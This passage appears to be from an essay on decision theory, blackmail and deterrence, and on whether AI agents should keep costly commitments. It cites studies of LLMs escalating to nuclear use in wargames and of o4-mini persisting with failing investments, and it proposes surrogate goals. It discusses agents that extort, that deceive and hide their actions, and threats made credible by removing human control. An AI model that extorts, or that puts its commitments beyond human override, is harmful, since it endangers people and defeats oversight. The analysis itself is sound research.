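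The other case, Mechanical Blackmail, does involve a threat. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her target $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the target sends her $1,000 within a day. She cannot stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay. A causal decision theorist would pay, since $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000, so the blackmailer starts the program. A functional decision theorist would refuse, and the blackmailer, predicting this, does not start it.

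Predictors make mistakes, so someone who would refuse may still receive a demand. If the chance is 0.09%, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 cost of a policy of paying. The target should then refuse even after receiving the demand, although refusing will cost her $1,000,000. If the chance is above 0.1%, she should pay.

The target is in the same position as someone whose deterrent threat has failed. The prospect of her refusal was supposed to deter blackmail, but she has been blackmailed anyway, and refusing now costs her $999,000 more than giving in. The blackmailer has nothing left to decide, because the program does the publishing.

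Suppose instead that the blackmailer has to publish the information herself. If the target pays whenever he can see that she would otherwise publish, an updateless blackmailer will adopt a policy of publishing if he refuses, because it earns her $1,000 and she never has to carry it out. If he would refuse whatever her policy was, she gains nothing by threatening him and will leave him alone. Like Gauthier's calculation in the case of Abigail and Burt, this one doesn't depend on who is in the wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that agents who choose this way resist extortion, but such agents would also extort people who give in.

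### Not on the table

The philosopher William MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that the theory violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most.

In his example, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her to death. The right one is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box. If she had predicted left, there would have been no bomb. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is alone in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

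In William MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent must take one of two boxes. She knows that the left box holds a bomb that will burn her to death, and that the right box is safe but costs $100. A highly reliable predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take the right box. Functional decision theory implies that she should take the left box and burn, because a policy of taking it almost always saves $100, at a one in a trillion trillion risk of death. MacAskill thinks this is absurd. His principle is that an agent who is certain what each option will lead to should choose the best one, and retaliation after a failed threat violates it in the same way.

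Abram Demski, who researches these theories, replied in the comments that the principle takes the wrong point of view. The story gives the probability of facing a bomb, so one can ask how well each policy does given that probability. Someone who complains about meeting the bomb is like a gambler who loses at excellent odds and then calls the bet irrational. In game-theoretic terms, Demski explains, updateless choice keeps the best overall strategy and drops Selten's requirement, which had ruled out the defender's threat.

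Demski shows that the theory is coherent, but his comparison to a gambler who has lost a bet leaves out the disputed decision. The gambler's stake is already gone, while the defender still has her 10 points and must decide whether to give them up.

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. She probably would not have been blackmailed if she were the kind of person who refuses, but this seems to him irrelevant to her choice: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

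Schwarz also disputes the claim that functional decision theorists do better. Among people who are already being blackmailed, those who pay do better than those who refuse, unless one also counts how rarely the refusers receive demands. That is the right measure for an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime, but he thinks the engineer could instead build a causal decision theorist with a vengeful streak. Blackmailers would avoid this agent too, and refusing to pay would be rational for it on the ordinary view.

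Like MacIntosh's proposal, this would give the defender new ends, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are describing an agent who retaliates without wanting to.

MacAskill proposes judging dispositions and acts separately, as Lewis and Parfit had done for retaliation. On this view, it can be right to be someone who refuses blackmail even though refusing is wrong.

Dai noticed a possible way around these objections. If a predictor works by simulating the agent, and the simulation sees the same things she does, then an agent looking at the bomb cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Suppose that each of the fifty simulates the defender under attack before deciding whether to attack, while the ten attack without simulating her. If she is someone who retaliates, there are fifty simulated attacks for every ten real ones. She can conclude that she is probably in a simulation, where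 retaliating will deter an attacker and save the real defender 100. Her expected gain from retaliating is 5/6 × 100 − 1/6 × 10, or about 82, even by causal reasoning.

This argument works only if she cares about the real defender as much as about herself. Dai conceded that a person who cares only about what happens to her would take the right box in Bomb, since a simulation ends as soon as it has chosen. He thought people plausibly do have such selfish values, but saw no point in building them into an AI. Attackers may also predict the defender without simulating her, perhaps by knowing that she accepts a certain theory. Schwarz, answering a similar argument about blackmail, said he was sure he was the real version of himself.

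*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, proposes to end the dispute by giving up the word "rational". Readers would instead make one general commitment now, to do in future whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who had made it would pay the driver, refuse the blackmailer and take the left box. She could admit that each act is irrational and say that she is honouring her past self's commitment.

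Parfit could accept nearly all of this, since he never denied that such a commitment might be worth making. The old question remains whether a person can make it just by deciding to. The post argues that she can, because people who tell themselves at night to get up early often do. Kavka would doubt that someone can so easily commit herself to burning to death when she thinks it pointless.

### What the attackers are looking at

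If the verdict is determined by whether the attack depends on the policy, functional decision theory needs a clear account of dependence. MacAskill points out that a predictor need not model an agent's reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural reading, functional decision theory would treat this as mere correlation and imply that a Scot should take both boxes.

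In deterrence, too, rivals may judge a government's resolve by its past conduct or by stereotypes about its people. If the fifty rely only on such evidence, their decisions do not depend on what she would do now, and she should not retaliate.

Demski suggests that the dependence may be partial. If some Scots choose as they do because of a fairy tale they all read as children, a Scot who imagines choosing differently should perhaps imagine that those who read the tale would choose differently too. A weak link might be enough for the defender, since she needs only about 11% of the fifty to respond to her policy.

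MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. Whether it does the same sums depends on what the sign means there. Schwarz worries about supposing that a mathematical function has a different output from its actual one, because this is a mathematical falsehood, from which anything follows. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working out what depends on a function's output, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

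These difficulties matter less when attackers can read a program's code. Demski notes that when the possible courses of events and their probabilities are given, as in the example of the hundred attackers, one can calculate the best policy without supposing that a false mathematical statement is true.

### How early is early enough?

Updateless choice judges policies from an earlier standpoint, and the best policy can depend on how early that standpoint is. Suppose a causal decision theorist rewrites herself on 1 February to follow whatever policy is best from then on. Her rivals decided in January by predicting what she would become. She reasons that nothing she does in February can causally affect those decisions, so she exempts these rivals from retaliation, preferring −60 to −66. They foresaw the exemption, so the fifty attack. Had she chosen her policy from a standpoint before January,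 she would have made no exemption and would have expected −11.

This seems to favour the earliest possible standpoint, but an agent knows less at earlier standpoints. MacAskill objects that someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches, but has since found that she prefers hummus, should not choose avocado because of her old beliefs. Demski has a good answer, that her policy can be to choose whichever she turns out to like. A policy can respond to evidence as long as the original beliefs allowed for that evidence.

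The harder case is when evidence supports a possibility that the defender's original beliefs ruled out. Suppose that an attack costs her 100 and retaliating costs her another 100. She starts out certain that, of every 100 potential attackers, 40 will never attack, 50 can be deterred, and 10 will attack regardless. She adopts a policy of retaliating because its expected value is −20, compared with −60 for not retaliating. In fact, only 5 in 100 can be deterred and 55 attack regardless, so her policy is really worth −110. No number of attacks will change it, because she judges every policy by the beliefs she began with.

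*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a LessWrong post from February 2024, and the discussion that followed it grant that updateless choice is exactly right for an agent who only wants to do as well as possible by its starting beliefs. But they argue that in a complicated world those beliefs will omit a great deal, so updateless agents may do worse on average. Such agents may also coordinate badly, because different starting beliefs can lead to incompatible policies.

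Open-minded updatelessness, a remedy proposed in 2023, would let an agent revise its starting beliefs when it thinks of a new possibility, and then reassess its policy using them. This would help a defender who had never imagined that her rivals might be so reckless. It would not release the defender in the original example from her threat, because she had always known that one attacker in ten would ignore it.

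### The race to commit

So far only the defender has chosen a policy, but attackers can choose theirs with hers in mind. The figures of −66 and −60 show why one of the fifty could gain by becoming someone who attacks whatever she would do, since retaliating against such an attacker is a mistake. Suppose she faces one of the fifty, who would gain 20 from an unpunished attack and lose 30 from a punished one. Each cell gives her result, then his.

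| | He heeds threats | He attacks regardless |
|---|---|---|
| She would retaliate | 0, 0 | −110, −30 |
| She would not retaliate | −100, 20 | −100, 20 |

If the defender's policy is settled and the potential attacker responds to it, he does not attack. If his policy is settled and she responds to it, he attacks and she does not retaliate. If each settles on a policy without regard to the other's, he attacks, she retaliates, and both get their worst result.

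Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, described the general problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Agents who choose purely by expected consequences will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat themselves. Each therefore gains by committing before the other does. In Kokotajlo's sense, an agent commits first if its policy is already settled when the other takes that policy into account, regardless of clock time. He argues that adopting updateless choice does not take an agent out of the race, because it is like "making a bunch of commitments all at once".

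Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve, early on, to punish bullies severely. They define bullying using different standard formulas for a fair division. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Suppose two agents are dividing ten units, of which the second can use at most five. The Nash solution makes the product of their shares as large as possible, which gives them five each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the units in proportion to the most that each agent could get, which gives the first about 6.7 and the second about 3.3. If each agent insists on the formula that favours it, they demand about 11.7 units in total, and each sees the other as a bully. In Kokotajlo's example, the two systems end up at war.

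Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents may not foresee this in time to commit to something more sensible, because the pressure to commit early is also pressure to commit before thinking the matter through. An agent that stops to study its rival may find that the rival has already committed, which gives it reason to give way. All the agents would do better if everyone waited and learned more, but each gains by committing before the others.

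Humans seldom fight ruinous wars over commitments of this kind, which is some reason for optimism. Kokotajlo thinks the comparison with humans may mislead, because few people can bind themselves for life on a whim, while a program might do it by altering its own code. He resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad that he had been unable to make the resolution binding. He was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem.

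A compulsory waiting period would prevent some collisions. Each side would announce its commitment, see the other's, and then confirm or withdraw its own. In the division of ten units, both agents would learn that their demands were incompatible while they could still change them. But an agent that expects its rival to back down still has reason to confirm its demand, and one that can bind itself in secret has reason to do so before the waiting period begins.

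## Should AI agents keep commitments that have become costly? (2019 to 2026)

A commitment race requires agents that can bind themselves, and developers can decide how much of that ability to give AI agents. If an agent is known to decide what to do afresh each time, nobody has reason to believe its promises or threats. If it keeps its commitments, others will believe its promises and threats, but it will occasionally carry out a failed threat, which leaves its owner worse off and helps nobody. In the example of the hundred attackers, the owner's expected payoff is −11 with an agent that keeps its commitments and −60 with one that decides afresh.

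### Why agents that can commit are useful and dangerous

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveys what can go wrong when many AI agents deal with one another. It defines commitment as making it impossible, or very costly, to back out. This fits Schelling's burned bridges better than Gauthier's resolve, which leaves the agent free to back down. The two are hard to tell apart in software, because a program that always retaliates cannot do otherwise, but its owner may be able to rewrite it.

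Their case for commitment begins with the problem that others have little reason to rely on an AI agent. Its owner can run it from anywhere and delete it when it has served its purpose, and a capable agent can deceive people and hide what it does. As a result, deals that would benefit both sides fall through, as Clarence and Doreen's did.

Software can also make some promises that people can't, such as a promise to forget a secret. An inventor could then show an unpatented design to a buyer's agent, which would report only whether it was worth the price. An agent can also follow instructions with more conditions than anyone could easily write into a contract. Hammond and colleagues add that an inability to make credible commitments may cause wars. On one hypothesis, the First World War came about partly because Germany feared Russia's growing power and Russia could not credibly promise not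 to expand its influence.

The same ability makes extortion easier. Ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data afterwards. Coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more common if their owners could make credible threats tied to complicated demands. A committed agent can also be easily exploited by anyone who adapts to it. For example, some have blamed the bankruptcy of the restaurant chain Red Lobster on its "Endless Shrimp" offer.

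Mistakes are also harder to correct. A threat may be credible only if no human can call it off, so an owner who wants to deter has a reason to remove human control. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report a survey experiment in which British members of parliament and the public found a Russian nuclear threat more credible when a computer would carry it out. Leaving a human in charge may not help much. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

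Hammond and colleagues recommend limiting where agents may make commitments and which kinds, and keeping humans involved when the stakes are high. They also suggest giving agents identifiers so that they can earn reputations. Reputation helps promises more than threats, because an agent can become known for carrying out threats that harm itself only by accepting that harm and escaping punishment. They admit that even for humans, it is not always obvious which commitments are worth having. For example, a state that refuses to negotiate with terrorists may sacrifice some lives now and save more later. They think such questions are often as much about principle as about consequences.

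### Is the builder's question the philosophers' question?

A builder decides everything the agent will do once, before any attack, so the right comparison is between −11 and −60. Morality aside, everyone in the philosophical dispute can accept that building the retaliator is the better choice. Parfit would say that the builder is like the man about to take the drug. It can be wise to build an agent that retaliates even though its retaliation would be irrational. Builders can also directly make an agent willing to retaliate, which Kavka's deterrer could only attempt to do to himself through a programme of re-education.

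The old question still matters to builders when someone can intervene. Suppose the owner can switch her agent off. After an attack, she ends at −100 if she does and −110 if she doesn't, so she faces the same choice that the defender faced without an agent. If the fifty expect her to switch it off, the agent deters them no better than she could have done alone. She needs either resolve of her own or an agent that she cannot stop, which is the kind Hammond and colleagues worry about.

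Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", as a commitment that would have been very hard to reverse. But according to Schwartz and Horowitz, the system passed launch authority to a lower-level official if it lost contact with the leadership. Even Perimeter may therefore have left a person to decide, after deterrence had failed, whether to carry out the threat.

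The question also comes back if the agent can reason about its actions. A simple program retaliates without considering whether it should, but an attacker can argue with an agent that runs on a language model. The attacker can say that the damage is done, that retaliation will only add to it, and that the threat has no further use. On the act-by-act view, this argument is sound. If Gauthier was right in 1984, the builder can give the agent a good reply. If Parfit was right, the builder has to make the agent ignore a sound argument or believe a false theory, and may reasonably worry about what else such an agent would ignore or believe.

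Copying helps the builder. Software is easy to duplicate, as Hammond and colleagues observe, so a builder may have a million customers whose agents run the same code. What one copy does after an attack is then good evidence of what the others would do. Like a defender with a reputation to protect, a copy could therefore have good reason to retaliate even on the act-by-act view, as long as it counted every customer's losses. But the customer who has just lost 100 pays the extra 10 herself, and she may prefer an agent that counts only her own losses.

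### What each position advises

Someone building an AI agent would design it quite differently depending on which position they accept. The table covers a single failed threat and a promise whose benefit has already arrived, in cases where nothing later depends on whether the agent follows through.

| Position | What to build | Failed threat | Promise that has paid off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act-by-act view | An agent that chooses afresh, with outside devices such as a deposit it can forfeit | Drops it unless a device makes that worse | Breaks it unless a device makes that worse |
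| Kavka, Lewis, Parfit | A retaliator, if the bet is good and the act is not too terrible | Carries it out, irrationally | Keeps it, irrationally |
| Gauthier in 1984, McClennen, updateless choice | An agent that follows the plan or policy that was best beforehand | Carries it out, rationally | Keeps it, rationally |
| Gauthier in 1994 | An agent that keeps commitments that have left it better off than making none | Drops it | Keeps it |
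| MacIntosh | An agent that comes to want what it committed itself to | Carries it out willingly | Keeps it willingly |

The Parfit row and the updateless row describe the same behaviour, so an engineer who cares only about behaviour can ignore the difference. The difference matters when the agent deliberates or when somebody has to decide whether to override it.

Gauthier's later rule is attractive for AI agents because it allows most of the cooperation that Hammond and colleagues want and rules out the threats they fear. But it is awkward to program, because the agent has to estimate how well it would have done without the commitment. The rule also lets the agent abandon a risky promise after bad luck, which is why the farmer's neighbour would not help her.

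Under a simpler rule, which gives nearly the same results, the agent keeps every commitment unless the party it made the commitment to releases it. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, he will not release the farmer from her promise, because he wants her help in return. An attacker will always release the defender from her threat to retaliate, because he does not want to suffer it. The agent therefore keeps its promises and drops its failed threats without having to estimate what would otherwise have happened. The farmer also keeps her risky promise, so she can expect 6.4 from the bargain instead of 5.

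Hammond and colleagues also suggest that builders study agents that can renegotiate their commitments when circumstances change. Renegotiation does little harm to promises, but it destroys deterrence. After an attack, both sides gain by agreeing that there will be no retaliation, so an agent that accepts every change that benefits both sides will never carry out a failed threat, and the fifty can foresee this.

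In the example, an agent that releases its attackers gets −60, which is 49 worse than the retaliator. Its owner has to rely on warnings, on devices that change what the agent will lose by backing down, or on the law. This matters little for a shopping agent, because courts and police can punish fraud and have reason to do so, since they have later cases to consider. It could be disastrous for an agent defending a state, which has no such court to rely on. The advantage is that the agent cannot extort. Abigail's threat to reveal the affair was worth 44 to her because Burt could expect her to carry it out. An agent acting for her under this rule would gain nothing by threatening him.

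The rule has at least two loopholes. Schelling's house buyer made his limit credible by betting with a third party, and an agent that keeps its promises can similarly promise an ally that it will retaliate against anyone who attacks. The ally has no reason to release the agent, so the promise commits it to carrying out the threat. The second loophole appears in the ransomware case, where a reliable promise to restore the data makes the extortion profitable. To close both, a builder would have to exclude promises to harm others and promises that form part of a threat, and agents would need to recognise such promises even when the other side has disguised them.

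### Threats between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and then, without seeing that move, announced a signal and chose an action. The signal could include a conditional threat, and the action did not have to match it. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model could see what its opponent had signalled and done over the last five turns. Occasionally the simulation replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side that made the move knew that this was an accident.

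Payne counted 285 conditional threats of the form "if you X, I will Y". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%). GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, of which 27% succeeded, Claude made 34, of which 29% succeeded, and Gemini made only ten. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude is not meaningful, since one fewer success would have put Claude at 26%.

These figures are a poor measure of deterrence. A threat meant to stop an opponent going further has worked if the opponent stays where it is, but Payne counts that as a failure. It is also unclear how much the threats contributed to the successes, because opponents de-escalated at almost the same rate, 25%, after nuclear-level actions in general.

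A record of following through had a clearer effect on what opponents thought of a model. On each turn, the models rated how reliably their opponent did what it said it would. In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 kept issuing warnings and then acting with restraint, and its opponents rated its resolve "highly credible" 43% of the time. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further, and the figure rose to 67%. Claude's rating barely moved, from 46% to 47%, and Gemini's fell from 31% to 23%. Payne concludes that opponents changed their view of GPT-5.2 when it began to carry out its threats. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models and won six of its eight games with deadlines.

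A record of restraint can also make further restraint credible. Payne thinks that opponents attacked GPT-5.2 in the open-ended games because they predicted that it would not retaliate. Credible threats did not keep the peace when Claude played itself. Each side rated the other as highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh.

These games don't show what a model would do in a paradoxical case of deterrence, where carrying out the threat would achieve nothing. Following through usually had a benefit in the games, because it could help a model's reputation on the next turn and escalating also won territory. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. For someone building an AI agent, the most important result is that the same model could seem incapable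 of carrying out a threat in one set of games and readily carry one out in another.

Payne's sample was small, and newer models have since superseded the ones he tested, as he expected. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all his games were in English. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a later game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, and say that nobody yet knows what causes such escalation. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames like these can expose failures but cannot show that a system is safe to use in a real crisis.

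### Persistence without a principle

An agent that sticks to its course may be keeping a commitment or just failing to cut its losses, a habit psychologists call escalation of commitment. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini for this habit in 6,500 trials of a task designed for people. The model played a company's financial executive. It put $10 million into one of two divisions, learned how that division had done, and then split another $20 million between the two.

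On its own, the model behaved much better than people tend to. It gave the division it had first chosen an average of $4.65 million of the new money when that division had done badly, compared with $14.41 million when it had done well. People typically persist most when they made the original mistake themselves, but the model gave slightly less to a failing division it had chosen than to one a predecessor had chosen.

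This changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. They kept backing the failing division in 99.2% of trials when they were equals, compared with 46.2% when one had the final say and the other only advised. In a last experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed one division for over twenty years and had stock options tied to it, a divorce under way and a child's college fees to pay. It gave the declining division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

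That last result is less damning than it looks, because an executive whose own money depends on a division has a selfish reason to keep supporting it. The experiments also tested only one model, which is now old. Still, in the discussions between equals, the model persisted even though it had no such motive and had made no promise or threat.

McClennen's resolute agent keeps to a plan because it was worth adopting, and reconsiders if something happens that she had not allowed for. Nothing in these results suggests that o4-mini applied any such test when it persisted. A builder who sees an agent keep a commitment to its own disadvantage therefore cannot assume that it would drop one that was never worth making. Testing this would mean giving the agent commitments that were worth making and others that were not, both alone and in groups, and checking whether it treats them differently.

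### Giving threats a harmless target

Two recent proposals try to get the benefits of commitment while avoiding some of the damage when threats fail. The first, from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), protects the target of a threat. In one of the paper's examples, Bob has an AI agent that acts for him in business, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his company unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she has wasted $100 and Bob has been harmed.

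Bob can prevent this harm by giving his agent a surrogate goal, an extra aim that matters to the agent but not to him. He makes the agent want to stop Alice from burning $100 as much as it wants to stop her from spending $100 on the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to herself. If the threat fails and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

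Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob 50, the advertisements would cost him 100, and his agent gives in to nine threats in ten. Without the surrogate goal, each threat costs him an average of 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55. With it, the average is 0.9 × 50 = 45. Alice does as well as before, so she has no reason to resist the change, whereas she would have one if Bob's agent refused all threats. She also has no reason to switch to threatening to burn money unless the agent is slightly less willing to give in to the old kind of threat.

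Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving a language model such a goal, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. The first explained the goal in the model's instructions, and the second trained the model on examples. The third used separate queries to check whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrite it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version. The fourth did the same but used a model specially trained for the rewriting.

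Training and a version of the three-query method worked about equally well, and both were far better than instructions alone. The three-query method had the fewest side effects, because the model handles anything other than a surrogate threat as it normally would. Training and instructions alone sometimes had strong unwanted effects on other behaviour. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model, so newer ones may do better. But these side effects are a practical warning about MacIntosh's proposal, since a builder who tries to instil a narrow desire for retaliation may instil a broader one.

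The old problem remains in the three-query method. When Alice threatens to burn her money, Bob would do best, at that moment, if his agent ignored the threat and kept the market. But if she expects the agent to ignore it, she will go back to threatening the advertisements. The agent therefore has to commit to giving in to harmless threats as often as it would to harmful ones, even though doing so looks pointless each time. Oesterheld and colleagues feared that a model would be less inclined to give in if it knew that no real harm would follow, and the separate queries keep it from knowing that.

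Surrogate goals could also make deterrence less terrible. If an attacker's agent cared as much about some harmless loss as about its citizens' lives, a defender could threaten that loss instead. This would answer much of Kavka's moral objection, because retaliation would no longer kill anyone. But it wouldn't make retaliation rational, since the defender would still lose 10 by carrying it out.

### Committing to a signal

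The other proposal is for defenders who may or may not want to fight when the time comes. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) start from two familiar ways for a state to show resolve. It can spend money on things like military exercises ("burning money"), or publicly stake its reputation on not backing down ("burning bridges"). They propose that the state instead adopt a rule, before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute, that sets which signal it will send in each case. The state remains free to fight or back down.

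A costly signal ordinarily works because a state that doesn't intend to fight would not pay for it. If the state has committed itself to a rule for when to send each signal, the signals only have to be distinguishable, so the cheapest will do. The costly signal may even come to mean weakness, because a state that is likely to be willing to fight saves money by sending it only in the rarer case where it is unwilling.

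Suppose there is a 70% chance that retaliating would cut the defender's loss from 100 to 90, so that she would rather fight. Otherwise retaliating adds 10 to her loss, as before. The fifty stay at home only if they think retaliation is at least 80% likely. Any loss from sending the signals is small enough to ignore.

| | Expected utility | Retaliates, times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | −55.8 | 42 |
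| Commits to an honest signal | −24.3 | 7 |
| Commits to retaliating | −9.6 | 10 |

The honest signal deters the fifty when she is resolved and invites them to attack when she is not. Binding herself to retaliate is better for her on average, but in three of the ten cases where she retaliates, she would rather not have done so. Sawada and colleagues find the same pattern in their model. States that can attach a large enough penalty to backing down do best by burning bridges, but this leads to more wars if it works by forcing unresolved states to fight. When states cannot make the penalty large enough, bluffing becomes common, and committing to a signal gives them a better result with less risk of war.

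They suggest that states could bind themselves to such rules through laws or automated systems. The American DEFCON scale already links levels of threat to visible and expensive steps. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara noted that the Soviet Union would see any reduction in alert and that the alert was using up spare parts.

The binding would have to be strong, because an unresolved defender who obeys the rule expects −60, while one who falsely signals resolve expects −10. Breaking the rule would therefore gain her 50 points, five times what the attacked defender saves by not retaliating. Still, a machine that keeps this commitment only tells the truth to its owner's disadvantage, and a mistake in it is much less likely to be fatal than a mistake in a machine that retaliates. The commitment doesn't help the defender in the paradoxical case. She never prefers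 to fight, so the fifty could only learn from an honest signal that they may attack.
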